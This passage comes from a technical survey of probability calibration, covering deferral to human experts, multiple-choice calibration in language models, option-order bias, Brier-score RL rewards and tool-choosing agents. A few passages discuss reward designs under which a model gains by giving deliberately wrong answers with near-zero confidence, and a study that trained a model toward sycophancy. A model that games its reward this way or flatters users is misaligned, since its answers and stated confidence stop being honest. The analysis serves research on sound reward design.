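Here t_j is 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much weight the experts get in training. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped, the team's accuracy was 92 percent with 8, 16 or 32 experts, about one point above a classifier alone. The asymmetric softmax, which had done best with one expert, fell from 86 to 78 percent. Its estimates of the experts' accuracy still depend on the option scores, so each additional expert disturbs the classifier's training.

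### Estimating skill from few answers

Learned deferral needs the person's answers on a large training set. A table of skills needs far fewer answers, but it is noisy. If the bank tests its clerk on twenty messages of each subject, an estimated skill of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.10. For the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the clerk's implied accuracy of 0.71 then has a standard error of about 0.065. About 5 percent of such tests would lead the bank to wrongly keep messages with this prediction, losing 0.11 per message. About a third would lead it to wrongly defer messages with (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), but that loses only 0.03 per message. The errors don't average out over messages, because the bank uses the same table for all of them.

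*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a way to choose whom to defer to using few test answers from each person. The method first finds a set of plausible options that contains the true one with a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the model answers. Otherwise the case goes to the person who was most accurate on test cases where both the true option and that person's answer were in the set. On skin lesions, with nine simulated experts and 140 test answers from each, one version of the method was right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent for the model alone and 80.6 percent for the best expert. The strongest learned method was right 89.2 percent of the time and deferred only 15 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for this version, but it used 8,000 answers per expert. With real annotators' labels on CIFAR-10, the learned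 method needed at least 11,000 answers per person to be reliably better than this one.

Filtering the test cases can overstate a person's accuracy. Suppose the bank's clerk labels 30 of 100 billing questions "password" and the rest correctly. Of 100 fraud reports, the clerk labels 40 "billing", 40 "password" and the rest correctly. If the plausible options are billing and fraud, the method drops every "password" answer and counts 90 correct answers out of 130, or 69 percent. But the clerk is right about only 90 of all 200 messages, or 45 percent. The higher figure is appropriate only if the clerk has to choose between billing and fraud.

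Bary and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes a person is equally skilled on all cases with the same true option. But a clerk may recognise fraud easily in long messages and miss it in short ones. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to relax this assumption without requiring thousands of answers. It trains a network to predict, from a few of a person's past decisions, whether that person will be right about a new image.

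### When the person knows something the model doesn't

A clerk may be able to phone the customer, and a doctor can examine the patient. The deferral rule still holds, because P(M = Y | x) already averages over whatever the person might learn. But the bank can't tell which messages the clerk will be especially good at unless something in the message predicts it.

Mozannar and Sontag use such private information to argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, partly because the expert has information the model lacks. A simple classifier trained on its own is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, whereas joint training would let it fit mainly the smaller one. The argument applies to models of limited capacity. With a flexible enough model, estimating the classifier's and the expert's accuracy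 separately and comparing them also leads to the best rule.

An answer from someone with independent information can also be worth having when that person is less accurate than the model. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) treats the answer as evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y = k \mid x, M = m) \;\propto\; p_k \; P(M = m \mid Y = k)$$

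For the prediction (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the bank should keep the model's answer if the only alternative is to accept the clerk's. If the bank asks the clerk anyway and the clerk says "password", multiplying each predicted probability by the clerk's rate of saying "password" when that option is correct gives weights of 0.18 for billing, 0.09 for password and 0.12 for fraud, so "billing" is still the best answer. If the clerk says "billing" or "fraud", the clerk's answer is the best one. Combining the two answers this way is right with probability 0.42 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the model alone and 0.57 for the clerk alone.

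*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the person's answer doesn't depend on the model's prediction once the true option is fixed. This assumption can fail because the same cases are often hard for both people and models. That may be why, on the noisiest ImageNet-16H photographs, combining human labels with a recalibrated GoogLeNet classifier gave an ECE of 8.0 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for the classifier alone. Recalibrating the combined probabilities reduced the ECE to 3.4 percent.

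*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to numerical forecasts. A weather model that always forecasts too high may look too inaccurate to be worth its fee, even though subtracting the bias would make it useful. The paper's method learns this correction while it decides which expert to ask. Early errors can make an expert seem worthless before the method has learned a good correction, so the method accounts for those errors when it estimates the value of the expert's answer. On four test streams, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used purchased answers unchanged.

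### When asking changes the answer or the cost

Most of these methods assume that the person answers as they would alone. Verma and Nalisnick cite a 2020 study in which AI advice misled physicians into wrong diagnoses, even when they had been confident at first. If the bank shows its clerk the model's label and the clerk adopts it half the time, the clerk's accuracy on messages with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) drops from 0.71 to 0.655. This halves the gain from deferring to 0.055, which is less than the cost of 0.08 per question. The bank should either hide the label or measure the clerk's skill with the label on display.

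Every deferral also makes the next one slower if the person is busy. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a queue in which each waiting case adds a holding cost in every period. If the expert finishes one case per period with probability μ, adding a case to a queue of length b raises the expected cost of clearing it by

$$\frac{c_{\text{hold}}\,(b + 1)}{\mu}$$

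With a holding cost of 0.01 and μ = 0.5, this is 0.02 for an empty queue and 0.12 when five cases are waiting. If we ignore the effect on later messages, the bank should defer a message with a gain of 0.11 only if four or fewer are ahead of it. In their tests on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert answered each question before the next arrived, but it greatly reduced losses when the expert was slower.

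A deployed system may also learn only from the cases it defers, because nobody checks the answers it keeps. If early luck makes the model look reliable at some confidence level, the system stops deferring there and gets no checked answers that could correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound for the model's accuracy, so the system defers more until enough answers have been checked. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) instead has the system ask for help on a small random share of the cases it would otherwise handle alone.

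## Language models answering multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question lists its options and has exactly one right answer, so a language model's probabilities for the option letters form a prediction vector. Researchers could easily check every probability in that vector against the answer key, but in most studies they check only the highest one.

### Before and after preference training

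Language models spend most of their training, called pretraining, learning to predict the next token of ordinary text under log loss, which tends to make their probabilities for answer letters fairly accurate too. Kadavath and colleagues reported this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that later training on human preferences made the model's calibration worse.

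In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a separate model that predicts the preferences, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70 percent of people prefer the first of two answers, a model that matched their preferences would make it 7/3 times as likely as the second, but training pushes the ratio well beyond that. The effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer letter, whether or not it is right.

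The study covered four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, one trained with RLHF and three with DPO. The models were chosen for their notably poor calibration, and Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B was left out because its calibration was decent, so the results don't show how common poor calibration is.

Their main remedy is to fine-tune the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with ordinary log loss on the correct letter. The table compares this with temperature scaling on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

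| Model | Confidence error: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned | Classwise error: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.071 |

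Fine-tuning had the lower confidence error on all four models, and temperature scaling had the lower classwise error on all four. On a science test not used to fit either method, fine-tuning had the lower classwise error on three models, and each method had the lower confidence error on two.

After fine-tuning, more than half of every model's classwise error must come from something other than overconfidence in the top option, such as a preference for certain letters, inaccurate probabilities for the lower options, or sampling noise. If the top option's probability is too high by g, the other three together are too low by g, so the four gaps add up to about 2g and average g/2. For the fine-tuned Llama model, g is 0.024, which accounts for a classwise error of 0.012, but the measured error is 0.058.

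A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty that pulls each vector towards a target. To build the target, Xiao and colleagues sort the questions into ten bins by confidence and set the top option's probability to the accuracy in its bin. The lower options get a compressed version of the model's original probabilities. Because the outcomes correct only the top option's probability, the penalty can't correct the model when it ranks two wrong answers in the wrong order.

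This version raised accuracy on the in-domain questions much further, from 62 to 83 percent for the Llama model, but left a confidence error of 0.090. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a critical accuracy, the highest that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. They argue that calibration and accuracy conflict above it. This can't be a general limit on confidence calibration, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, like the constant rain forecast, removes the confidence error at any accuracy above chance. The conflict is better read as a limit of this kind of fine-tuning.

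Preference-trained models aren't always overconfident. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 95.7 percent and an ECE of 0.123 on multiple-choice questions about patient records. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.043 of the ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. The later Llama-3.3-70B was almost as accurate and had an ECE of 0.039.

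Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. The model's ECE on 1,000 questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38), so the result is not evidence of the collapse in the paper's title. The training may have been too weak, since the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began.

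### Letters are not classes

In a quiz, option C may be an antibiotic in one question and a peace treaty in the next, whereas "fraud" in the bank's classifier means the same thing for every message. A classwise calibration check over letters therefore pools unrelated answers, and overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others.

The model that names one of two diseases with confidence 0.6 is right for 20 percent of the patients it assigns to disease 1 and all of those it assigns to disease 2, so its classwise error by disease is 0.4. Suppose each patient becomes a two-option question with the diseases in random order. When option A gets 0.6, it is equally likely to be disease 1 or disease 2, so it is correct in (20 + 100)/2 = 60 percent of cases. When it gets 0.4, it is correct in 40 percent. The classwise error by option letter is therefore zero, although the error by disease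 is still 0.4.

A calibration check over answer letters still detects general overconfidence and a preference for particular letters. To find out whether a model assigns too little probability to rare diseases or dangerous actions, the analyst has to label the options by meaning and group the cases by those labels.

Sahoo also fitted matrix scaling on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. It lowered ECE from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the flattering one, and raised their accuracy by 1.5 and 3 percentage points, respectively. The matrix adjusts the scores for the answer letters without using the content of the options, so apart from chance it can improve accuracy only by correcting a letter preference or exploiting an uneven answer key.

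### What option order does to the vector

Suppose a model would give probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to billing, password and fraud if the option letters had no influence, but labelling an option A doubles its probability before the three are rescaled to sum to 1. The three rotations of the list then give three different probability vectors.

| Option listed as A | Billing | Password | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
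| Billing | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Password | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Fraud | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The bank assigns a loss of 10 to missing a fraud report, 1 to missing a password problem and 2 to abstaining. The true expected loss from answering "billing" is 1.3. When fraud comes first on the list, the expected loss calculated from the model's probabilities is 2.09. This is higher than the loss from abstaining, so the bank abstains on a message it should have answered.

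Multiplying probabilities and rescaling them is called perturbation in log-ratio geometry. The letter preference acts this way, so it adds a fixed vector to the log-ratios. Each option takes each letter once over the three rotations, so averaging the log-ratios cancels the preference exactly and recovers (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Averaging the probabilities instead gives (0.59, 0.31, 0.11), which is slightly off but leads to the same decision.

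The log-ratio view is more useful when running every question several times takes too much compute. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes PriDe, a method that separates the model's prediction into one part for the options' contents and one for their letters. PriDe estimates the letter part by reordering the options of a few test questions, then removes it from the predictions on all later ones. This works to the extent that the model's preference for certain letters stays the same from question to question.

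Rotating the list takes one run per option, so four runs for a four-option question, while trying every order takes 24. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the evidence on remedies and reports that neither telling a model the order is random nor having it reason first eliminates the bias. Researchers disagree about whether the letter or the position matters more. One study of 43 models found a preference for "A" that persisted when the order was random.

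Ordinary test scores hide much of a model's position bias because the right answer is spread evenly over the letters. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the right answer at A for every question, then at B, and so on, and compares the scores. Even that test detects only changes in the chosen answer. According to *Bits or permutations?*, an experiment that tried every order on four commercial models could detect position bias only when accuracy was between about 60 and 95 percent. Above that range, a position preference rarely changes the answer, but it could still double the probability of one less likely option relative to another.

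### Free answers as a many-way classifier

Multiple-choice questions are a special case of the approach in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which groups sampled answers by meaning. Each group's share of the 50 sampled responses is one entry in the prediction vector, and the largest share is the confidence.

The paper proposes an explanation of why pretraining would calibrate this confidence when nothing in the training asks for it. Suppose a model's largest group has probability 0.7 on certain questions, and the answer is right 60 percent of the time. Making every response in that group less likely, so that its total falls to 0.6, would lower the expected log loss:

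$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696 \quad\longrightarrow\quad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

The paper proves that a model is confidence calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind can lower its log loss. It then assumes that pretraining finds any correction that is easy to learn. When the model writes its first token, it needs some estimate of how its responses will divide among the groups to make this correction, because that token affects which answers remain likely.

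The explanation leads to predictions about where calibration should fail, and tests on more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style mostly confirmed them. Pretrained models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the more accurate ones were not visibly better calibrated. Models trained further for use as assistants were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on example answers under log loss preserved calibration reasonably well, but DPO then damaged it, which supports the explanation because DPO doesn't use a proper score.

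Models also became poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning. This happened even with pretrained models, which became underconfident. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the same answer and the others scatter, the confidence in that answer is 0.6, but such majority answers were almost always right. One proposed explanation is that the model can't easily predict, before reasoning, which answer it will reach. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration tended to be poor where the add-on predicted badly.

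The theorem extends to canonical calibration. According to the paper, models probably won't have this kind of calibration, though some intermediate kinds could emerge. The correction for confidence depends on one number, while canonical calibration may need a separate correction for each probability vector, and there are far too many vectors for a model to learn them all. This problem is less severe with four answer letters than with thousands of possible free answers. The experiments measure only confidence, so they don't show whether less frequent answers, such as those a model gives in five or ten of 50 runs, are right as often as their shares imply.

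### Stated probabilities

Michael and colleagues collected a stated probability for every option but scored only the top one, although their data could also be used to check the lower-ranked options. For the top option, the models were underconfident on science questions and reading passages, except for the small Llama-3.1-8B. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where accuracy averaged 59 percent.

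For three of the models, Michael and colleagues could compare stated probabilities with token probabilities. The ECEs were similar, though slightly lower for the stated probabilities. The token probabilities tended to be higher, as one would expect when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Rewards based on the Brier score

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model samples its answer from p = (p₁, p₂, p₃), the expected reward is 0.6p₁ + 0.3p₂ + 0.1p₃. This is highest when p = (1, 0, 0), so the reward favours complete certainty.

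Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtract a Brier penalty. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, and it then equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. On a set of trivia questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, a Qwen model trained this way had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62 percent, compared with 0.37 and 63 percent under the plain reward. On six other kinds of question, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the plain reward.

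*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50 percent chance of being right. With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, giving that answer with an honest confidence of 50 percent has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero gets almost 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25, but this version also becomes exploitable if the developer gives the penalty more weight than the reward for being right.

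A model can also reach a low ECE after this training while its confidence hardly varies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of their responses before training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each confidence value in proportion to how often the model produces it, so the probabilities of the rare low values hardly change. In Qwen3-8B, the Brier reward lowered ECE, but confidence got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, the share of right answers fell by 39 percent, while average confidence fell by 10 percent. Wang, Luo and colleagues propose first fine-tuning the model on responses with a wide, balanced range of confidence values. This improved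 both calibration and separation with five different rewards.

All these methods train one number per answer. A similar reward can train the whole vector when the options are listed. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open implementation that samples option a with probability p_a and pays c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the samples, the resulting change in the model follows

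$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a \;=\; \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The last sum is the Brier score of the full vector, so errors in the lower options count too. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) instead has the model write out a probability for every option after reasoning about each. It judges the results by accuracy, Brier score, ECE and the separation of right from wrong answers, none of which isolates the lower options.

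*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trains a model to give three different answers to an open question, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. Top-1 calibration error covers only the first answer, while set calibration error compares the predicted probability that at least one of the three is right with how often that happens. The table shows both errors, and "plain" means the model was rewarded only for right answers.

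| Task | Top-1 error, one answer, Brier | Top-1 error, three answers, Brier | Set error, three answers, plain | Set error, three answers, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Trivia with missing paragraphs | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Of the three tasks, only the trivia questions have a single right answer. On these, the Brier reward slightly improved the three-answer model's set error, but the model's confidence in its first answer was much worse calibrated than that of the model trained to give one answer. Puri and colleagues found that even after training, the three-answer model tends to make its confidences sum to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30 percent of the time. A sum of 1 would be correct in a multiple-choice question, where the list is complete, so this failure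 comes from leaving out an option for "none of these".

### Recent scores for more than the confidence

Some open models are still severely overconfident. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model answered 69 percent of the English questions with a confidence above 0.99, but only 66 percent of those answers were correct. Its raw Brier score was worse than that of a uniform guess. Scaling with a single temperature removed most of the ECE but required a temperature of 8.7. With four options, that lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.39 if the other three share the remainder equally. The second model, Jais, had a low ECE after scaling because its confidence on nearly every question was close to its average accuracy, which gives little help in deciding when to abstain.

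Some developers now train small "decision models" that return a probability for every option instead of writing an answer. These models can also need recalibration. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports that one of them had an ECE between 0.06 and 0.47 on six tasks as shipped, and between 0.02 and 0.11 after temperature scaling.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) uses ECE to score the confidence and the Brier score to score the whole probability vector. After temperature scaling, decision models and conventional text classifiers had indistinguishable ECEs on familiar data, but one decision model, Strands Decider 2B, had a significantly worse Brier score than both classifiers. The difference in Brier score could come from calibration loss or from refinement loss. The comparison also included OpenAI's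 GPT-6 Luna, which answered in text and returned no probabilities to score.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) includes a classwise measure called "static calibration error". *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) proposes a check that uses every probability but needs only one comparison. Entropy is the log loss a model would have on average if its predicted probabilities were correct, so a model passes if its average entropy equals its average log loss.

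The check was designed for text in general, but it also works on a list of options. For the bank's prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the entropy is 0.90. If the true shares are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the average log loss is 1.12, so the check detects the error even though the confidence is exactly right. It would not detect the same kind of error for a prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because the log loss is then the same whichever of the two lower options is true.

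## Agents choosing tools and actions

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it can ask the user a question, stop, or call a tool such as a web search or a payment system. The probabilities the model gives to these actions look like a prediction vector, but they don't always express a belief about which action is right.

### Policies and beliefs

A belief gives the probability that each action is right, while a policy gives how often the agent takes each action. Suppose that for one kind of request, a web search is right 60 percent of the time, a database query 30 percent and a calculator 10 percent. The belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is then perfectly calibrated. An agent that used the same numbers as its policy would be right in only 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46 percent of cases, while one that always searched would be right in 60 percent. The best policy is therefore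 (1, 0, 0), although those numbers would be badly overconfident as a belief.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers pushes a model towards giving one option all the probability, e.g. (1, 0, 0), as it does on multiple-choice questions. After such training, a probability near 1 for a tool's name may mean only that the agent nearly always uses that tool. An analyst can still treat the probability as a forecast and compare it with how often the tool was the right choice, but a large calibration error is then not evidence that the policy is bad.

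In this field, "calibration" can also mean choosing the type of action that fits the situation. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of multi-turn tool calling, uses the word this way and explicitly distinguishes it from the calibration of probabilities.

### When more than one action is right

Suppose an agent gives each of two equivalent search engines a probability of 0.45 and a calculator 0.10. Since either engine would work, the agent has a 90 percent chance of acting correctly. But its confidence in any single tool is at most 0.45, so a rule that makes it abstain below 0.8 would stop it unnecessarily.

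Adding the two probabilities fixes this if the sum is calibrated, but the cat-or-dog example showed that calibrating each probability separately doesn't guarantee a calibrated sum. The order of the steps also matters. Temperature scaling with T = 2 and then adding gives search a probability of 0.81, while adding first gives 0.75. A temperature fitted on a list with duplicates may therefore be wrong for the merged list.

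In this example, the chances that each action is acceptable are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. They sum to 1.9, so a single softmax can't represent them, because its outputs must sum to 1. The model can instead estimate a separate yes-or-no probability for each action.

How a model splits its choices between equivalent tools is weak evidence of how uncertain it is. *BiasBusters* (2025) measured how far several models' choices among interchangeable programming interfaces departed from an even split. Most models strongly favoured either particular interfaces or particular positions in the list, and a few did both. Rewording the instructions changed the favourites without removing the bias. A model that splits its choices 50–50 between two equivalent tools seems less confident than one that splits them 90–10, although both are equally likely to pick an acceptable tool.

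Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. They compared fifteen ways of estimating confidence, including agreement among repeated samples. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Right answers | Accuracy | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence |
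|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 92.3 |

As the number of right answers rises, accuracy increases because the questions become easier, but agreement among the samples falls because they spread over more right answers. Agreement is three points above accuracy on questions with one right answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. Stated confidence hardly changes and is far too high throughout. From one right answer to six, agreement falls by 15 points for this model but by only 6 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers.

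The remedy from Wang, Ni and colleagues adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the most common one. It did better than existing methods when the questions had different numbers of right answers. But the sum includes wrong answers too, so it can be high when a model splits its probability between two answers and only one is right. The paper tests how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones, which doesn't show whether answers given a confidence of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time.

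### Which acceptable action is best

When acceptable actions differ in quality, the agent needs to rank them. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for models that give a probability to every possible ordering of a list. Because five items have 120 orderings and ten have more than three million, the paper also defines weaker forms of calibration for smaller groups of items and for the top few places. Calibration on full orderings implies both weaker forms, but neither of them implies the other.

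A model can be calibrated on every pair of tools and still misjudge how likely each tool is to be the best choice. Suppose a model considers all six orderings of tools A, B and C equally likely. In fact, half of the users prefer A to B and B to C, and the other half have the reverse order. Each tool beats each other tool half of the time, as the model predicts, so the model is calibrated on every pair. But it gives B a one-in-three chance of being the best tool, although B is never the best.

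Thies and colleagues applied their measures to reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. In a standard reward model, the difference between two scores is the log-ratio of the two preference probabilities. Calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy across these models, so measuring accuracy doesn't replace checking calibration. The result doesn't show that better-calibrated reward models lead to better choices.

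### When the list of tools changes

Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total is correct when a tool is removed because evidence has ruled it out. Suppose an agent gives search a probability of 0.6, the database 0.3 and the calculator 0.1, and the user then says that no web search is needed. The database rises to 0.75 and the calculator to 0.25, so the log-ratio between them stays at log 3.

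The same update fails when the search engine is merely offline, because requests that need a search keep arriving. If each request has only one suitable tool, the database is still right for 30 percent of all requests, but its renormalised probability is 0.75. The agent needs a "none of these" option, which should be given the search engine's original probability of 0.6.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on paired tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and refuse or ask about the other. When the problem was a missing tool, the models handled both versions correctly in 67 percent of pairs on average, their best result on any kind of problem. They did so in 28 percent of pairs when the problem was conflicting evidence.

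Adding a tool can also distort the probabilities. Suppose search has a probability of 0.6 and the calculator 0.4, and a developer installs an exact copy of the search engine. If the copy gets the same logit, the new probabilities are (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The ratio of each search engine to the calculator is still 3:2, but the total for search has risen from 0.60 to 0.75 without any new information about the request. The calculator should stay at 0.4, and the two search engines should split the remaining 0.6 in any proportion, as in (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

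Removing the copy from that correct vector causes the opposite error. Renormalising gives search 0.43 and the calculator 0.57, so the agent switches to the calculator even though search is still right 60 percent of the time. Assuming fixed log-ratios is sensible only if the tools being added or removed are not substitutes for any of the others.

Long tool lists probably contain many near-substitutes. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) describes a setup with 58 tools and cites Anthropic's observation that wrong tool choices are among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names. Grouping tools by function before computing confidence would avoid the errors from duplicates, but someone has to decide which tools are interchangeable. For example, two payment tools with different limits should not be grouped together.

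### Confidence before and after a tool call

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, distinguish an agent's confidence that it should call a tool from its confidence in its final answer. An agent can be 95 percent sure that a question needs a search and only 40 percent sure of what it found. The two kinds of error also have different consequences, since an unnecessary call wastes time and money, while a wrong answer may mislead the user. They therefore recommend calibrating the two confidences separately and setting a threshold for each.

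They credit this distinction to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which itself contrasts kinds of tool. The paper compares a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: answering without tools, using tools when prompted to, and using them after reinforcement learning. The tools were a search engine for factual questions and code execution for mathematics problems. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

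| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a failed program produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The design can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. An average confidence of 0.87 in wrong answers is still severe overconfidence. The trained code agent had an ECE of about 0.69 on both AIME tests, as high as the worst result for search.

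They then trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. With the Brier reward of Damani and colleagues, the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfamiliar set of factual questions fell from 0.44 to 0.05, but its accuracy also fell, from 41 to 24 percent. Accuracy may have fallen because the reward gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. When the chance p of being right is 0.1, an honest attempt earns an average of only p² = 0.01, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

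The alternative reward separates right answers from wrong ones. If its two weights are equal, it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta\,\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where q is the stated confidence. The honest choice q = p is still the best one, and it now earns p + βp², which is at least 0.1 when p = 0.1. With this reward the model kept its accuracy of 41 percent, and its ECE was 0.15.

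Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, study the choice between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user, and saying that the request is impossible. They measure uncertainty by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the response. After ordinary reinforcement learning on these decisions, the share of cases that they class as wrong but low in uncertainty rose from 34.5 to 70.2 percent for Qwen3-4B. Their own reward gives more credit for a right choice when the right response has a lower perplexity than the wrong one.

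| Training | Right decisions | Unsupported tool calls | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 |
| With the uncertainty term | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 |

The uncertainty term gives the most correct decisions, but a bank whose tools move money might still prefer ordinary reinforcement learning, which led to a third as many unsupported calls. Perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is, including the text that the agent passes to the tool, so it isn't the probability that a decision is right.

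A model's internal state can predict whether a task needs a tool better than its written output can. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. They trained a logistic regression probe on the model's activations just before it begins to answer. The probe separated tasks that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model.

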